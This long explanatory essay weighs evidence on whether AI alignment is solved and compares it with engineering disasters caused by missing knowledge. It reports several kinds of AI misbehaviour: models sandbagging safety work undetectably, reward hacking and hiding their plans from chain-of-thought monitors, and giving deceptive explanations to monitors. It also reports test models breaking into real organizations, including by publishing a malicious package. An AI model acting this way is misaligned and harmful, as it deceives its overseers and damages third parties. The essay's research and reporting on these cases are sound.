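Outside testers also depend on the developer for access. Apollo could not see Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's evaluation awareness with that of an older model, GPT-5.5. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, did see Sol's chain of thought when it evaluated the model in June. But METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published, and that its measurement of Sol's abilities depended heavily on METR's analytical choices.

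Developers can monitor a model in use if tests before release cannot settle how it will behave. OpenAI uses a second model to read Astra's reasoning and actions and flag misbehaviour. Researchers can score such a monitor by multiplying the share of bad runs it catches by the share of innocent runs it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Using a measure of this kind, OpenAI found that monitors reading only the chain of thought generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, mostly because Astra's written reasoning was shorter and less informative. Monitors that saw everything also generally did worse on Astra, but those that saw only actions did better.

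Monitoring only a model's actions is probably enough to expose highly destructive behavior. It helps much less when a model deliberately does poor work, because the failures look like ordinary mistakes. In a passage quoted by the AI news site Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked. His worry is not a finding, and OpenAI's statement implies that its tests may be unable to confirm it or rule it out.

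Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) measures this ability by how long the tasks would take a person. It estimates that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks of probably 15 to 40 minutes. The figure is rough because Astra came close to exhausting the test suite. The same group had earlier predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

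OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. It adds that the second finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to escape monitoring, and that Astra otherwise violates restrictions less often. The two findings are not entirely independent. In the coding simulation, OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour by judging the chain of thought, so less informative reasoning could by itself lower the number of flags. This problem does not affect the workplace tests in the same way, because a leaked file or an unauthorized purchase is a visible outcome. Astra's behaviour has probably improved, but the size of the improvement in the simulation is less certain than the count of flags suggests.

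### Why a model behaves well

Someone who understood why Astra behaves well could predict its behavior in conditions that nobody can test, as engineers did for the Parker Solar Probe. OpenAI's own account shows that the company is far from this understanding. It measured how often models could follow instructions about the form or content of their written reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Developers want this ability to be low, because monitors can trust written reasoning less when a model can shape it at will. On reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

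OpenAI noticed, measured and published the change, but does not know why the figure rose so much. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalize the content of the reasoning directly, and that changes in the model's design did not cause the rise. The ability grew during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to work without written reasoning, but this correlation doesn't establish a cause.

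Interpretability research is the most direct way to find such explanations. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in alignment methods, gives the main reason for hope in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). A more capable model can become better at pretending to be aligned during a test, but it is not clear that it will also become better at not thinking about the pretence. If it does not, researchers who could read its thinking would have a check that keeps working as models improve.

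A 2026 method by Bar-Shalom and colleagues is a modest step in this direction. It looks for misbehaviour in a model's attention maps, which record how strongly the model connects each part of a text with the others, and is meant to work on new models without retraining. Such a detector recognizes patterns that accompany misbehaviour, but it doesn't explain what the model is pursuing, and it may miss new kinds of misbehaviour that produce unfamiliar patterns. OpenAI is still investigating alternatives to reading Astra's reasoning, and it lists monitoring of internal activity as one of them.

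Researchers understand some causes of misalignment in small, controlled cases. They build "model organisms", which are deliberately misaligned models, to study how misalignment arises and whether a remedy works. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) explains that success and failure are measurable in these settings. In one experiment that Hubinger describes, researchers trained a model on invented documents about an AI that tries to please the program scoring its answers. They then trained it to show some of the traits in the documents, and it acquired the others without further training. Hubinger suggests teaching good traits the same way, by training a model on the ones people can easily check so that it acquires the rest. But the researchers knew which traits to look for because they had chosen them, and nobody has such a list for an ordinary model.

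### Hubinger's and Leike's readings

Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, both alignment researchers at Anthropic, disagree mainly about what success in aligning today's models implies for later ones. Leike wrote in early 2026 that alignment increasingly looks solvable. Hubinger had written a few months earlier that it remained hard and unsolved, even though he considered most current models pretty well aligned.

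The falling rates in OpenAI's tests fit Leike's view. A common argument for optimism is that if the current model is aligned, it can help people check a slightly more capable successor, which can then help with the next, so people never have to judge a system far beyond them. Hubinger supports using models for alignment research, but points out that people would have to align the model that does the research, which may itself require solving some of the hard problems. OpenAI's admission about covert underperformance makes this objection more pressing, because an assistant that deliberately did poor safety research could leave the next model misaligned without anyone noticing.

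Hubinger compares the possible levels of difficulty of alignment to building a steam engine, landing on the moon in the Apollo programme, and settling P versus NP, an open problem in mathematics and computer science. He thinks alignment would be at the steam-engine level if developers only had to train away faults they can easily detect, and he expects them to succeed at that. He thinks it could still be at the Apollo level despite the success so far, because developers have mostly met easy versions of the problem. The misaligned models of 2025 wrote their bad intentions in their reasoning, misbehaved blatantly and treated invented scenarios as real.

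Hubinger worries most about training that rewards a model for influencing the world over long periods, for example by running a business. Acquiring resources and influence helps a model score well in such training, so enough of it may produce an agent that pursues long-term goals of its own. That agent would have reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed its goals, and further training based only on results would then not correct them. In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance that this route would be catastrophic at 20 to 25%. He has since lowered his estimate for another route, in which a model becomes misaligned just from learning to predict text, from 5–10% to 1–5%.

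Hubinger has revised his views in response to good news, but by his account developers had not yet done large-scale training of the kind under which the danger mainly arises. Success with current models is therefore weak evidence about that danger. However, his argument also depends on steps that nobody has observed together in a production model, and his percentages are personal estimates.

Some of the signs that made misalignment easy to detect in 2025 had weakened by the time OpenAI released Astra. Models had become more aware of being evaluated, and their written reasoning had become less informative. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) reproduces a post of 12 September 2026 in which Hubinger wrote that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe".

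Other employees have reported similar fears about their companies' unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to a summary in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, their main worries about training were that reinforcement learning can teach advanced models to game their rewards and bypass safeguards, and that models increasingly conceal their reasoning. The most advanced models reportedly give deceptive explanations to satisfy monitors. Some insiders thought the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

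IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the employees are unnamed, and outsiders have no measurements of the unreleased models to compare with their accounts. People who speak to reporters may also be more worried than their colleagues. Still, their concern about hidden reasoning fits a trend that OpenAI had measured in Astra. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". This prediction about the next models agrees with Hubinger's prediction about where checking models by their behaviour will stop working.

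### The claim that alignment is impossible

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, November 2026) makes a stronger claim than Hubinger's. It argues that human values do not provide a single fixed target, that nobody can guarantee in general that an AI will meet even a specified target, and that aligned systems could still harm society. It is a position paper and contains no new proof. The argument for the second claim relies partly on other people's theorems, so its strength depends on what those theorems assume.

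The most relevant results that Großmann cites, from a 2026 paper by Agarwal, concern deciding whether a system satisfies an alignment property on every possible input. This problem is NP-hard for simple networks in which information flows one way, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as the networks grow. It is undecidable for systems that can perform any computation, so no method can answer correctly in every case. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify such a property when the range of inputs is open-ended.

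The undecidability result does not strictly apply to real models, because they run on computers with finite memory. Somebody could in principle test every input up to a fixed length, but a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^5,000 different texts of 1,000 fragments, so nobody could finish. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to check than the worst network of its size. The result about finite observations fits real testing best, but it only rules out certainty from observations alone. Engineers who understand a mechanism can predict cases they have not observed.

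These theorems count against a universal procedure for certifying whatever model a training run produces, but not against building a restricted system that people can verify. Ordinary software has a similar limit. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running, but programmers routinely structure their programs so that they can prove they will stop. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. Developers of general-purpose models do not currently restrict them in this way, so this is of limited help with Astra.

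Großmann argues that rare failures accumulate when people use a system millions of times, and that copying or interaction between systems can spread a single failure. This is his reply to the objection that society never gets perfect guarantees, even for bridges. His argument is a good reason to demand very low failure rates, but it leaves open how much harm each failure does, which could range from a small, isolated mistake to one that nobody can reverse.

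The third claim does not depend on the theorems. Großmann cites experiments in which groups of AI agents pursued business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He concedes that none of these studies showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The experiments therefore show that safety training for individual models does not ensure good group behaviour, but they cannot show how fully aligned agents would act together.

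### Current models and much stronger ones

The third question remains unanswered for current models. Developers cannot explain in general why a model behaves well, and OpenAI could not explain a large change in one of its own models. The second question has a partial answer that is becoming less reliable. Monitoring and varied tests still catch many failures, and most people can accept the uncertainty as long as the failures are small enough to correct.

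Both of these questions are open for much stronger models, and developers might no longer be able to answer the first. They can train a model toward good behaviour only if someone can recognize that behaviour. Hubinger wrote in 2025 that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing their work directly, although another model's help was useful when the work was long. Once a model's plans contain faults too subtle for any reviewer to find, a high test score may mean only that the model has satisfied the reviewer. Developers can anticipate this and decline to rely on the score, but no existing test can replace it.

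## Engineering disasters caused by phenomena the designers did not know

Engineers in older fields have also had to rely on tests that could not reproduce the conditions they cared about, and some of their machines failed. The unsolved-science view has precedents outside AI if careful and competent teams have met disaster purely because they lacked a piece of knowledge. Kroll and colleagues argue that at Chernobyl, Bhopal and Challenger, somebody had the knowledge and failed to use it. If that was always the case, history supports the operational view.

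### Downer's epistemic accidents

Since the 1970s, most social scientists who study disasters have looked for missed warnings. The British sociologist Barry Turner noticed that disasters tended to follow a series of ignored danger signals, and his successors tried to explain why people ignore them. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, John Downer (2010) argues that some accidents have no such signals. He calls these epistemic accidents, which happen because a technological assumption proves false even though people had had logical and well-founded reasons to hold it.

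His argument starts from how engineers test machines. They cannot deduce how a machine will perform from blueprints and equations alone, so they try it out. No test reproduces every real-world condition, so they rely on a theory of what matters to choose which conditions to include. That theory rests on earlier tests, which were shaped by earlier theories. If the theory leaves something out, the test probably will too, and the machine will perform as predicted in the test. A more careful team running the same test would get the same reassuring result.

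Downer supports this with a sceptical philosophy of science, which holds that logic and experiment can never completely settle any fact. But his conclusion about engineering requires only that engineers have incomplete theories and limited time and money for tests.

He contrasts epistemic accidents with the ones that Charles Perrow attributes to chance combinations of small faults. Such a combination may never happen twice, but a false belief about metal affects every aircraft that engineers design relying on it, so the accident is likely to recur until somebody finds the cause. Epistemic accidents are also more likely when a design goes well beyond past experience, and engineers learn something general from them.

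The phrase "well-founded reasons" is open to argument, because almost any mistake looks reasonable to the people who made it. To see how much of a disaster came from ignorance, it helps to distinguish what nobody knew, what others knew but the team did not, and what the team knew but did not act on.

### Aloha Airlines flight 243

Downer's own example is a Boeing 737 flying from Hilo to Honolulu on 28 April 1988. At 24,000 feet, an 18-foot length of the upper fuselage tore away, and the wind swept a flight attendant out of the cabin. The pilots landed the plane, and the other 94 people on board survived.

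Boeing had planned for a torn fuselage. Its engineers divided the skin into panels about ten inches square, bordered by "tear straps" that would divert a spreading crack so that a flap of skin opened and let the air out in a controlled way. They allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long, because they thought the worst damage would come from a broken engine blade. To test the design, they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section, and the skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights it was designed for, and produced no major cracks.

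The Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights, about 60% of the number the test section survived. But the test section was new, properly glued and dry. The aircraft was 19 years old and flew in warm, salty air, and the glue between its overlapping sheets of skin had partly failed. Boeing had intended the glue to carry the load between the sheets. Where it failed, the rivets carried the load instead, and small cracks grew from many neighbouring rivet holes.

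Engineers believed that no crack of this kind could grow from invisible to 40 inches between two inspections. They had not considered that many small cracks could join up. Suppose that rivets are an inch apart and a half-inch crack runs through every hole along a 50-inch line. The longest crack an inspector can measure is half an inch, but half the metal along the line is already cracked. When one of the uncracked strips between the holes tears, the strips next to it have to carry its load and may tear too. The whole line can then open almost at once into a crack too long for the straps to stop.

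The FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a review of the accident by the US aviation regulator, suggests that ignorance was only part of the cause. Airlines had reported corrosion in these joints since 1970. Boeing stopped using the glued design in 1972 and told airlines that year to inspect for corrosion. In 1974 it told them to look for fatigue cracks as well, before anyone had seen one in service. By 1987 cracks had appeared, and Boeing issued an alert covering all the joints. The FAA made inspection compulsory only for the pair most likely to crack, partly because of the amount of work involved, and the joint that failed was not one of them.

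The airline had its own failings. It scheduled heavy maintenance by flight hours, although metal fatigue depends mainly on the number of flights, and its short island routes accumulated flights about twice as fast as Boeing had assumed. It split its largest inspection into 52 packages, and mechanics did some of them overnight on aircraft that had to fly the next morning. Boeing had warned the airline about the deteriorated condition of its older 737s, but the FAA's inspector could not get access to Boeing's findings. US accident investigators named the airline's maintenance programme as the probable cause. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*, one member of the investigating board dissented and wanted to spread the responsibility across the whole airline system.

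Downer answers that US accident reports conventionally assign blame, and that any maintenance department looks untidy under close examination. He also argues that mechanics could see the cracks without understanding them. His argument explains why the tear straps failed better than it explains why the aircraft was flying that day, because an airline that followed Boeing's alert in full might well have found the damage.

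The false belief that gave engineers confidence in the straps also made the inspections worse. The planners of a special inspection programme for ageing aircraft left out the thin fuselage skin because they expected any tear to be obvious and harmless.

### The de Havilland Comet

The Comet, the first jet airliner in scheduled passenger service, is a better example of careful people who lacked a fact. The main account is the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), which Lord Cohen wrote with three technical advisers. The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice the height of other airliners, and its cabin had to hold a pressure difference about 50% greater than usual. De Havilland knew that it had no past experience with these conditions. British rules required a cabin designed for twice the working pressure.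 The company designed the cabin for two and a half times the working pressure and tested it to twice.

De Havilland's engineers believed that a Comet cabin that survived twice its working pressure would not fail in service from fatigue, the slow cracking of metal under repeated loads. The British airworthiness authority and other experts agreed. When doubts arose about fatigue in pressure cabins, the company tested the front section of a cabin in 1953 by repeatedly applying the working pressure. The section lasted 18,000 cycles before a crack at the corner of a window ended the test. At that time, no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurized flights, and the company was aiming for a life of about 10,000.

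On 10 January 1954, a Comet airliner broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurized flights, killing all 35 people aboard. On 8 April, another crashed near Naples after 900 pressurized flights, killing 21 people. The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, then put a complete Comet in a water tank and simulated repeated flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of 3,060 flights, including those the aircraft had made before the test, and the failure began at the corner of a window.

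The 1953 section had lasted about six times as long, and the main suspected cause was the company's own strength test. Engineers had already pressurized that section about 30 times to between one and two times its working pressure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the metal at a window corner has a stress of 40 units at working pressure and stretches permanently above 50. At double pressure the stress would otherwise reach 80, but stretching keeps it at 50. When the engineers release the pressure, the stress falls by the full 80 units, from 50 to minus 30, because the surrounding skin now squeezes the stretched metal. Each simulated flight then takes the corner from minus 30 to plus 10. The same corner on a new aircraft goes from zero to 40 on every flight, so it is under more tension and cracks sooner.

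So the test that provided the company's safety margin had probably also toughened the specimen. Cohen's advisers considered this at least a partial explanation. The test section also had a stiff bulkhead near the windows, which may have changed the stresses there. The fatigue lives of cabins built to the same drawings can differ by a factor of nine or more, so one specimen is a poor guide to the weakest aircraft in a fleet.

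Before mid-1952, the industry had not realized that pressure cabins needed special precautions against fatigue. Metal fatigue in general was familiar enough that the Crown's lawyer opened the inquiry with a novel about it, according to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*. Cohen's advisers also knew of cases in which engineers had deliberately overloaded a part to make it resist fatigue. The company's chief structural engineer knew that the earlier loading might have lengthened the specimen's life, but he thought 18,000 cycles left an ample margin. Cohen found this reasonable given what people knew at the time, and did not blame the company.

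Ignorance explains the 21 deaths near Naples less well. The airline had grounded its Comets the day after the Elba accident. A committee reviewed possible causes, such as fire, engine failure and fatigue in the wings, and ordered modifications to cover what the airworthiness authority's chairman called "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The committee thought fire was the most likely cause. De Havilland's designers did not suspect the cabin, because they thought the 1953 test had removed any doubt about it. The government's air safety advisers acknowledged that nobody had found a satisfactory cause for the accident, but recommended that the Comets fly again. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March, 16 days before the Naples accident.

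These people were conscientious, and they knew the central fact was missing. The director of the government laboratory ordered the tank test ten days after the Naples accident, and it began in early June. The test required a large effort but no new science, so he could have ordered it in January. The navy was still raising wreckage off Elba, and by August it had recovered about 70% of the aircraft by weight, far more than anyone had expected in March. A rule that kept the fleet on the ground until somebody found the cause would have saved the second aircraft, even if nobody had guessed that the cause was fatigue.

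### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November in a wind of about 42 miles an hour. Its main span was 2,800 feet long, but its deck was only 39 feet wide and had edge girders only 8 feet deep, which made it exceptionally flexible. The engineers Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff investigated the collapse for the US Federal Works Agency and concluded in 1941 that the designers had provided properly for steady loads, including steady wind pressure. The designers had not allowed for the motion that wind could set up in such a flexible deck.

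On the last morning the deck began to twist. A twisting deck changes the airflow around it, which can push the deck further in the direction it is already turning. If the wind adds more energy during each twist than friction removes, the twists keep growing, even in a steady wind. If each twist is 1% larger than the last, their size doubles about every 70 twists.

No bridge engineer in 1940 had a theory that predicted this motion, though aircraft engineers had a theory of a similar motion in wings, called flutter. Wind had also wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including the Brighton Chain Pier in 1836 and the Wheeling bridge over the Ohio River in 1854, and witnesses had described the decks heaving and twisting before they failed. Later designers tended to blame these failures on the crude construction of an earlier age. They had better theories of static loads,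 which encouraged them to build longer and more slender spans.

By the summer of 1940 everyone involved knew that the Tacoma Narrows Bridge moved. It had rippled in the wind since its construction, and local people called it Galloping Gertie. The state tried to damp the motion with cables and buffers, and hired F. B. Farquharson, an engineering professor, to study it with models. Farquharson proposed changes to the shape of the deck only days before the collapse, too late to build them. The state kept the bridge open until the last morning, when officials closed it to traffic. The only death was a dog in an abandoned car. The officials could see that the deck was moving dangerously without having to understand flutter.

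### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954, in a test code-named Castle Bravo, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15.

The lithium in the bomb's fuel was about 40% lithium-6 and 60% lithium-7. The designers relied on lithium-6, which absorbs a neutron and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily and releases a great deal of energy. They treated lithium-7 as practically inert, but a fast enough neutron can break it into helium, tritium and another neutron. The bomb therefore produced far more tritium than the designers had calculated, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium in its casing.

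Harold Agnew, a physicist who worked on the tests, later recalled that the laboratory's measurements had missed this reaction. That is close to Downer's pattern, because the designers calculated correctly from measurements that left out something important. But the ignorance was not very deep, since a physicist could have worked out from known nuclear masses that the reaction was possible. The team lacked a measurement of how often it happened.

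The mistake about lithium made the fallout worse, but it did not put anyone in its path. At a briefing around midnight, the commanders learned that the winds had become less favourable and that some were blowing toward Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 100 miles to the east, but they went ahead. American authorities had evacuated Rongelap before the much smaller tests of 1946, but in 1954 they did so only two days after the explosion. Fallout also made the 23 crew members of the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone, ill, and the radio operator died that September. If fallout were proportional to yield, a 6-megaton explosion would have produced 40% as much, and the same winds would have carried it toward the same people.

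The organizers then enlarged the danger zone to about 570,000 square miles. They had learned that their calculations underestimated yields, so they also raised their estimate for the next test, Castle Romeo, from 4 megatons to 8. The test, on 27 March, produced 11 megatons.

### Precautions that work without the missing knowledge

The De Havilland and Boeing cases support the claim that discipline helps engineers carry out known procedures but does not give them procedures that nobody has developed. De Havilland could have repeated its fatigue test perfectly on a dozen sections that had already been through the strength test, and all of them might have given the same false reassurance. Boeing could have run its test for another 150,000 cycles without learning anything about the effect of salt water in a failed joint.

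The organizations could still limit some of the damage their ignorance did. Some precautions work only if designers correctly predict what will go wrong. The 40-inch allowance and the double-pressure test were generous margins, but they guarded against the wrong failure. Other precautions, such as closing a bridge, grounding a fleet or evacuating an atoll, protect people even when nobody can explain the failure. The decisions in these histories that are hardest to excuse, returning the Comets to service and firing Bravo in a doubtful wind, concerned precautions of this second kind.

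Discipline also affects how quickly people learn from an accident. After Aloha, regulators required airlines to control corrosion, and later required manufacturers to show through full-scale tests that widespread cracking would not occur within an aircraft's intended life. Downer notes that investigators could learn so much because the aircraft landed. He expects that other aircraft would have failed in the same way if it had disappeared over the ocean.

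Organizations can also choose how far to go beyond what they know. Downer points out that aircraft makers were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials, despite the obvious advantages, because they would have lost the benefit of decades of experience with how aluminium fails. In 1980 the head of the FAA told Congress that understanding aircraft takes fifty to seventy years. AI developers replace their most capable models within months, so on Downer's account they should expect more surprises than aircraft makers do.

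These four cases cannot show how often a careful team escapes a hazard it does not know about, because people remember the teams that did not escape. The Parker Solar Probe's engineers, for example, may have been lucky in ways that nobody has had reason to investigate.

### Whether there is a next attempt

After the Comet accidents, de Havilland planned a redesign with lower stresses in the cabin, and the whole industry could use the tank test's findings in later aircraft. Downer attributes much of the reliability of modern aviation to hundreds of such accidents, which killed thousands of people. According to the publisher's summary of Downer's later book, *Rational Accidents*, undetectable errors can remain in even the most rigorous assessments of technologies that society cannot allow to fail, such as nuclear reactors.

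People who hold the unsolved-science view think advanced AI belongs in this group and is a worse case than a reactor. After a Comet airliner broke up, people could still ground the others, but a very capable AI might prevent its developers from correcting it.

Christiano's answer, that people can learn from failures before one is fatal, applies here too. OpenAI did this when it built a new test after the attack on Hugging Face. If he is right, AI developers will have an equivalent of the tank test before a fatal failure.

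The Comet's history suggests that people must both survive a failure and explain it correctly to learn from it. In May 1953, eight months before the Elba accident, a Comet broke up in a violent storm near Calcutta. An Indian court blamed the storm, and the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation inquiry saw no good reason to doubt this, so nobody learned anything about fatigue from that wreck. Fatigue caused the Elba accident, but the experts who studied it thought fire was more likely, and they looked for the right cause only after a second loss. If a technology allowed no second loss, its developers would have to find the right explanation while failures were still small.

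The engineers filled the Comet cabin with water and tested it in a tank, because bursting it with air would have released as much energy as a 500-pound bomb and destroyed most of the evidence. Water hardly compresses, so the cabin split without exploding and the engineers could find where the crack started. Alignment researchers use model organisms for a similar purpose. Unlike a cabin in a tank, however, current models often recognize a test and may behave differently because of it.

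## Implementation errors that could defeat a correct alignment technique

De Havilland's engineers built the cabin they intended, and it failed because of something they didn't know. AI developers could have the opposite problem, knowing what to build but failing to build it. Suppose researchers found a technique that reliably produced aligned models when people applied it correctly. A company would still have to implement it in code, data and equipment, and a mistake at any stage could leave the company with a model that had not really been through the technique.

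Even if researchers had shown that rewarding a model for admitting its mistakes makes it honest in general, developers could still implement the technique incorrectly. An engineer can get a plus or minus sign wrong in the reward code, and the people who rate sample answers can misread their instructions. Programmers build thousands of training environments, each with a task, some tools and a scoring rule, and some may be impossible to complete without cheating. The grader, often another AI model, may receive text that the technique requires people to hide from it. At release, staff may load the wrong version of the model or leave a safeguard off. Testers may also be wrong about the conditions under which they are testing the model.

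### The sign error of 2019

A well-documented case of the first mistake occurred in OpenAI's experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, a tiny model by current standards. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano co-wrote, described the experiments.

In one experiment, the team wanted the model to continue passages from books in a positive tone. People read four continuations of each passage and picked the best. The team trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices, so that it could give any continuation *y* of a passage *x* a score *r(x, y)*. Reinforcement learning then strengthened whatever produced high scores. A model that pursued the score alone would have drifted into incoherent text, so the team subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original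 model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

Here π is the probability the model being trained assigns to a text, ρ is the probability the original model assigned to it, and β sets the size of the penalty. The first term pushes the model toward text that people like, and the second keeps its text fluent.

A code reorganization introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the total reward would usually have produced gibberish, presumably because it also turns the penalty for drifting from natural language into a reward. But the same bug separately reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled and the penalty still kept the model close to natural language. The model learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The raters' instructions told them to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and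 the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

A sign error does much more harm than careless rating. Let ε be a random error in each score that averages zero and has nothing to do with the text:

$$\text{Random errors:}\quad \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[r+\varepsilon] = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[r]$$
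$$\text{Sign error:}\quad \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[-r] = -\min_\pi \mathbb{E}[r]$$

𝔼[*r*] is the average score of the model's texts. Random errors cancel out over many texts, so they slow training but don't change its target. A sign error changes the target to the lowest possible average score, and training moves the model toward it with the same data and computing power.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the original model writes an excellent text (score +3) 1% of the time, a terrible one (score −3) 1% of the time, and an average one (score 0) otherwise. Ideal training under the formula for *R* multiplies each text's probability by *e* to the power *r*/β, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If β is 0.5, excellent texts rise from 1% to about 80% of the output. If the sign of *r* is reversed, terrible texts rise to about 80% instead.

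### Errors in training recent models

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that staff had seen signs of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward intended for honesty. Staff restored a copy of the model saved before it learned these habits and changed the environments to keep it from learning them again.

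Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in 2025, tended to reward hack, and Anthropic did not notice until late in training. The company built better monitoring for later models, but by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. If a grader penalizes a model for planning to cheat in its chain of thought, the model may learn to stop cheating, or it may keep cheating and learn only to stop writing down its plans.

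In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software, required environments and rewards to meet an agreed specification, and recertified every repaired environment before using it. It flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reports in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the chain-of-thought error affected 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos and two other Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI had made the same kind of mistake, letting graders read the chain of thought in some of the training of its recent models. It found out when it built an automatic detector and scanned past runs. OpenAI published evidence that the mistake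 had not made the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood reviewed that evidence.

Safety documents can contain mistakes too. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that testers had looked for weaknesses by attacking one key component of its monitoring system rather than the full system.

Anthropic trained a large Opus-class model on 80 real training environments with flaws that models had exploited or could exploit, to find out how much harm such environments can do. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other computers. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several public models.

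The Decoder reported a similar result from an earlier Anthropic experiment, in which a model that learned to cheat in real programming environments also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imagined bad actors. So a mistake in scoring coding exercises can affect far more than how a model writes code. But the newer experiment concentrated on the 80 flawed environments, so it does not measure how much damage a few would do when mixed with many sound ones.

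### Misconfigured tests

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the exercises, had left the internet connection open.

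Each of the three models reached a real target in a different way:

- Claude Opus 4.7 looked for a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. It broke into the real company in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling staff to install a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name in the main public registry for the Python programming language. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour, and the model used passwords and keys from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
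- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had not noticed the break-ins. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the problem for about six months. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections before the tests, or monitoring the runs as they happened, would have helped reveal it sooner. In August, the company found transcripts that its first search had missed, including one of a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

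In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its test.) It based this view on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation.

In September Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. Its researchers had edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and restarted it from various points in the transcript. When they made it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same computer outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize a real system. The company concluded that its models had been reckless and that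 their reasoning had been biased toward continuing.

Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet. Isolation would have protected the organizations, but the models would have been just as reckless, and their behavior might have gone unnoticed. So the operational failure caused the damage, but it also exposed misalignment more severe than the company's pre-release audits had indicated.

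### When an error is silent

None of these errors caused a catastrophe, and the developers started fixing them once they knew about them. Someone who holds the unsolved-science view can argue that this is typical, because most bugs make a product worse in ways that people notice, and a company can fix them by working harder. For example, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during the delay. On this view, implementation errors cause delays and embarrassment, but catastrophe comes from a false theory of alignment, which could produce a model that does everything well until it is too powerful to correct.

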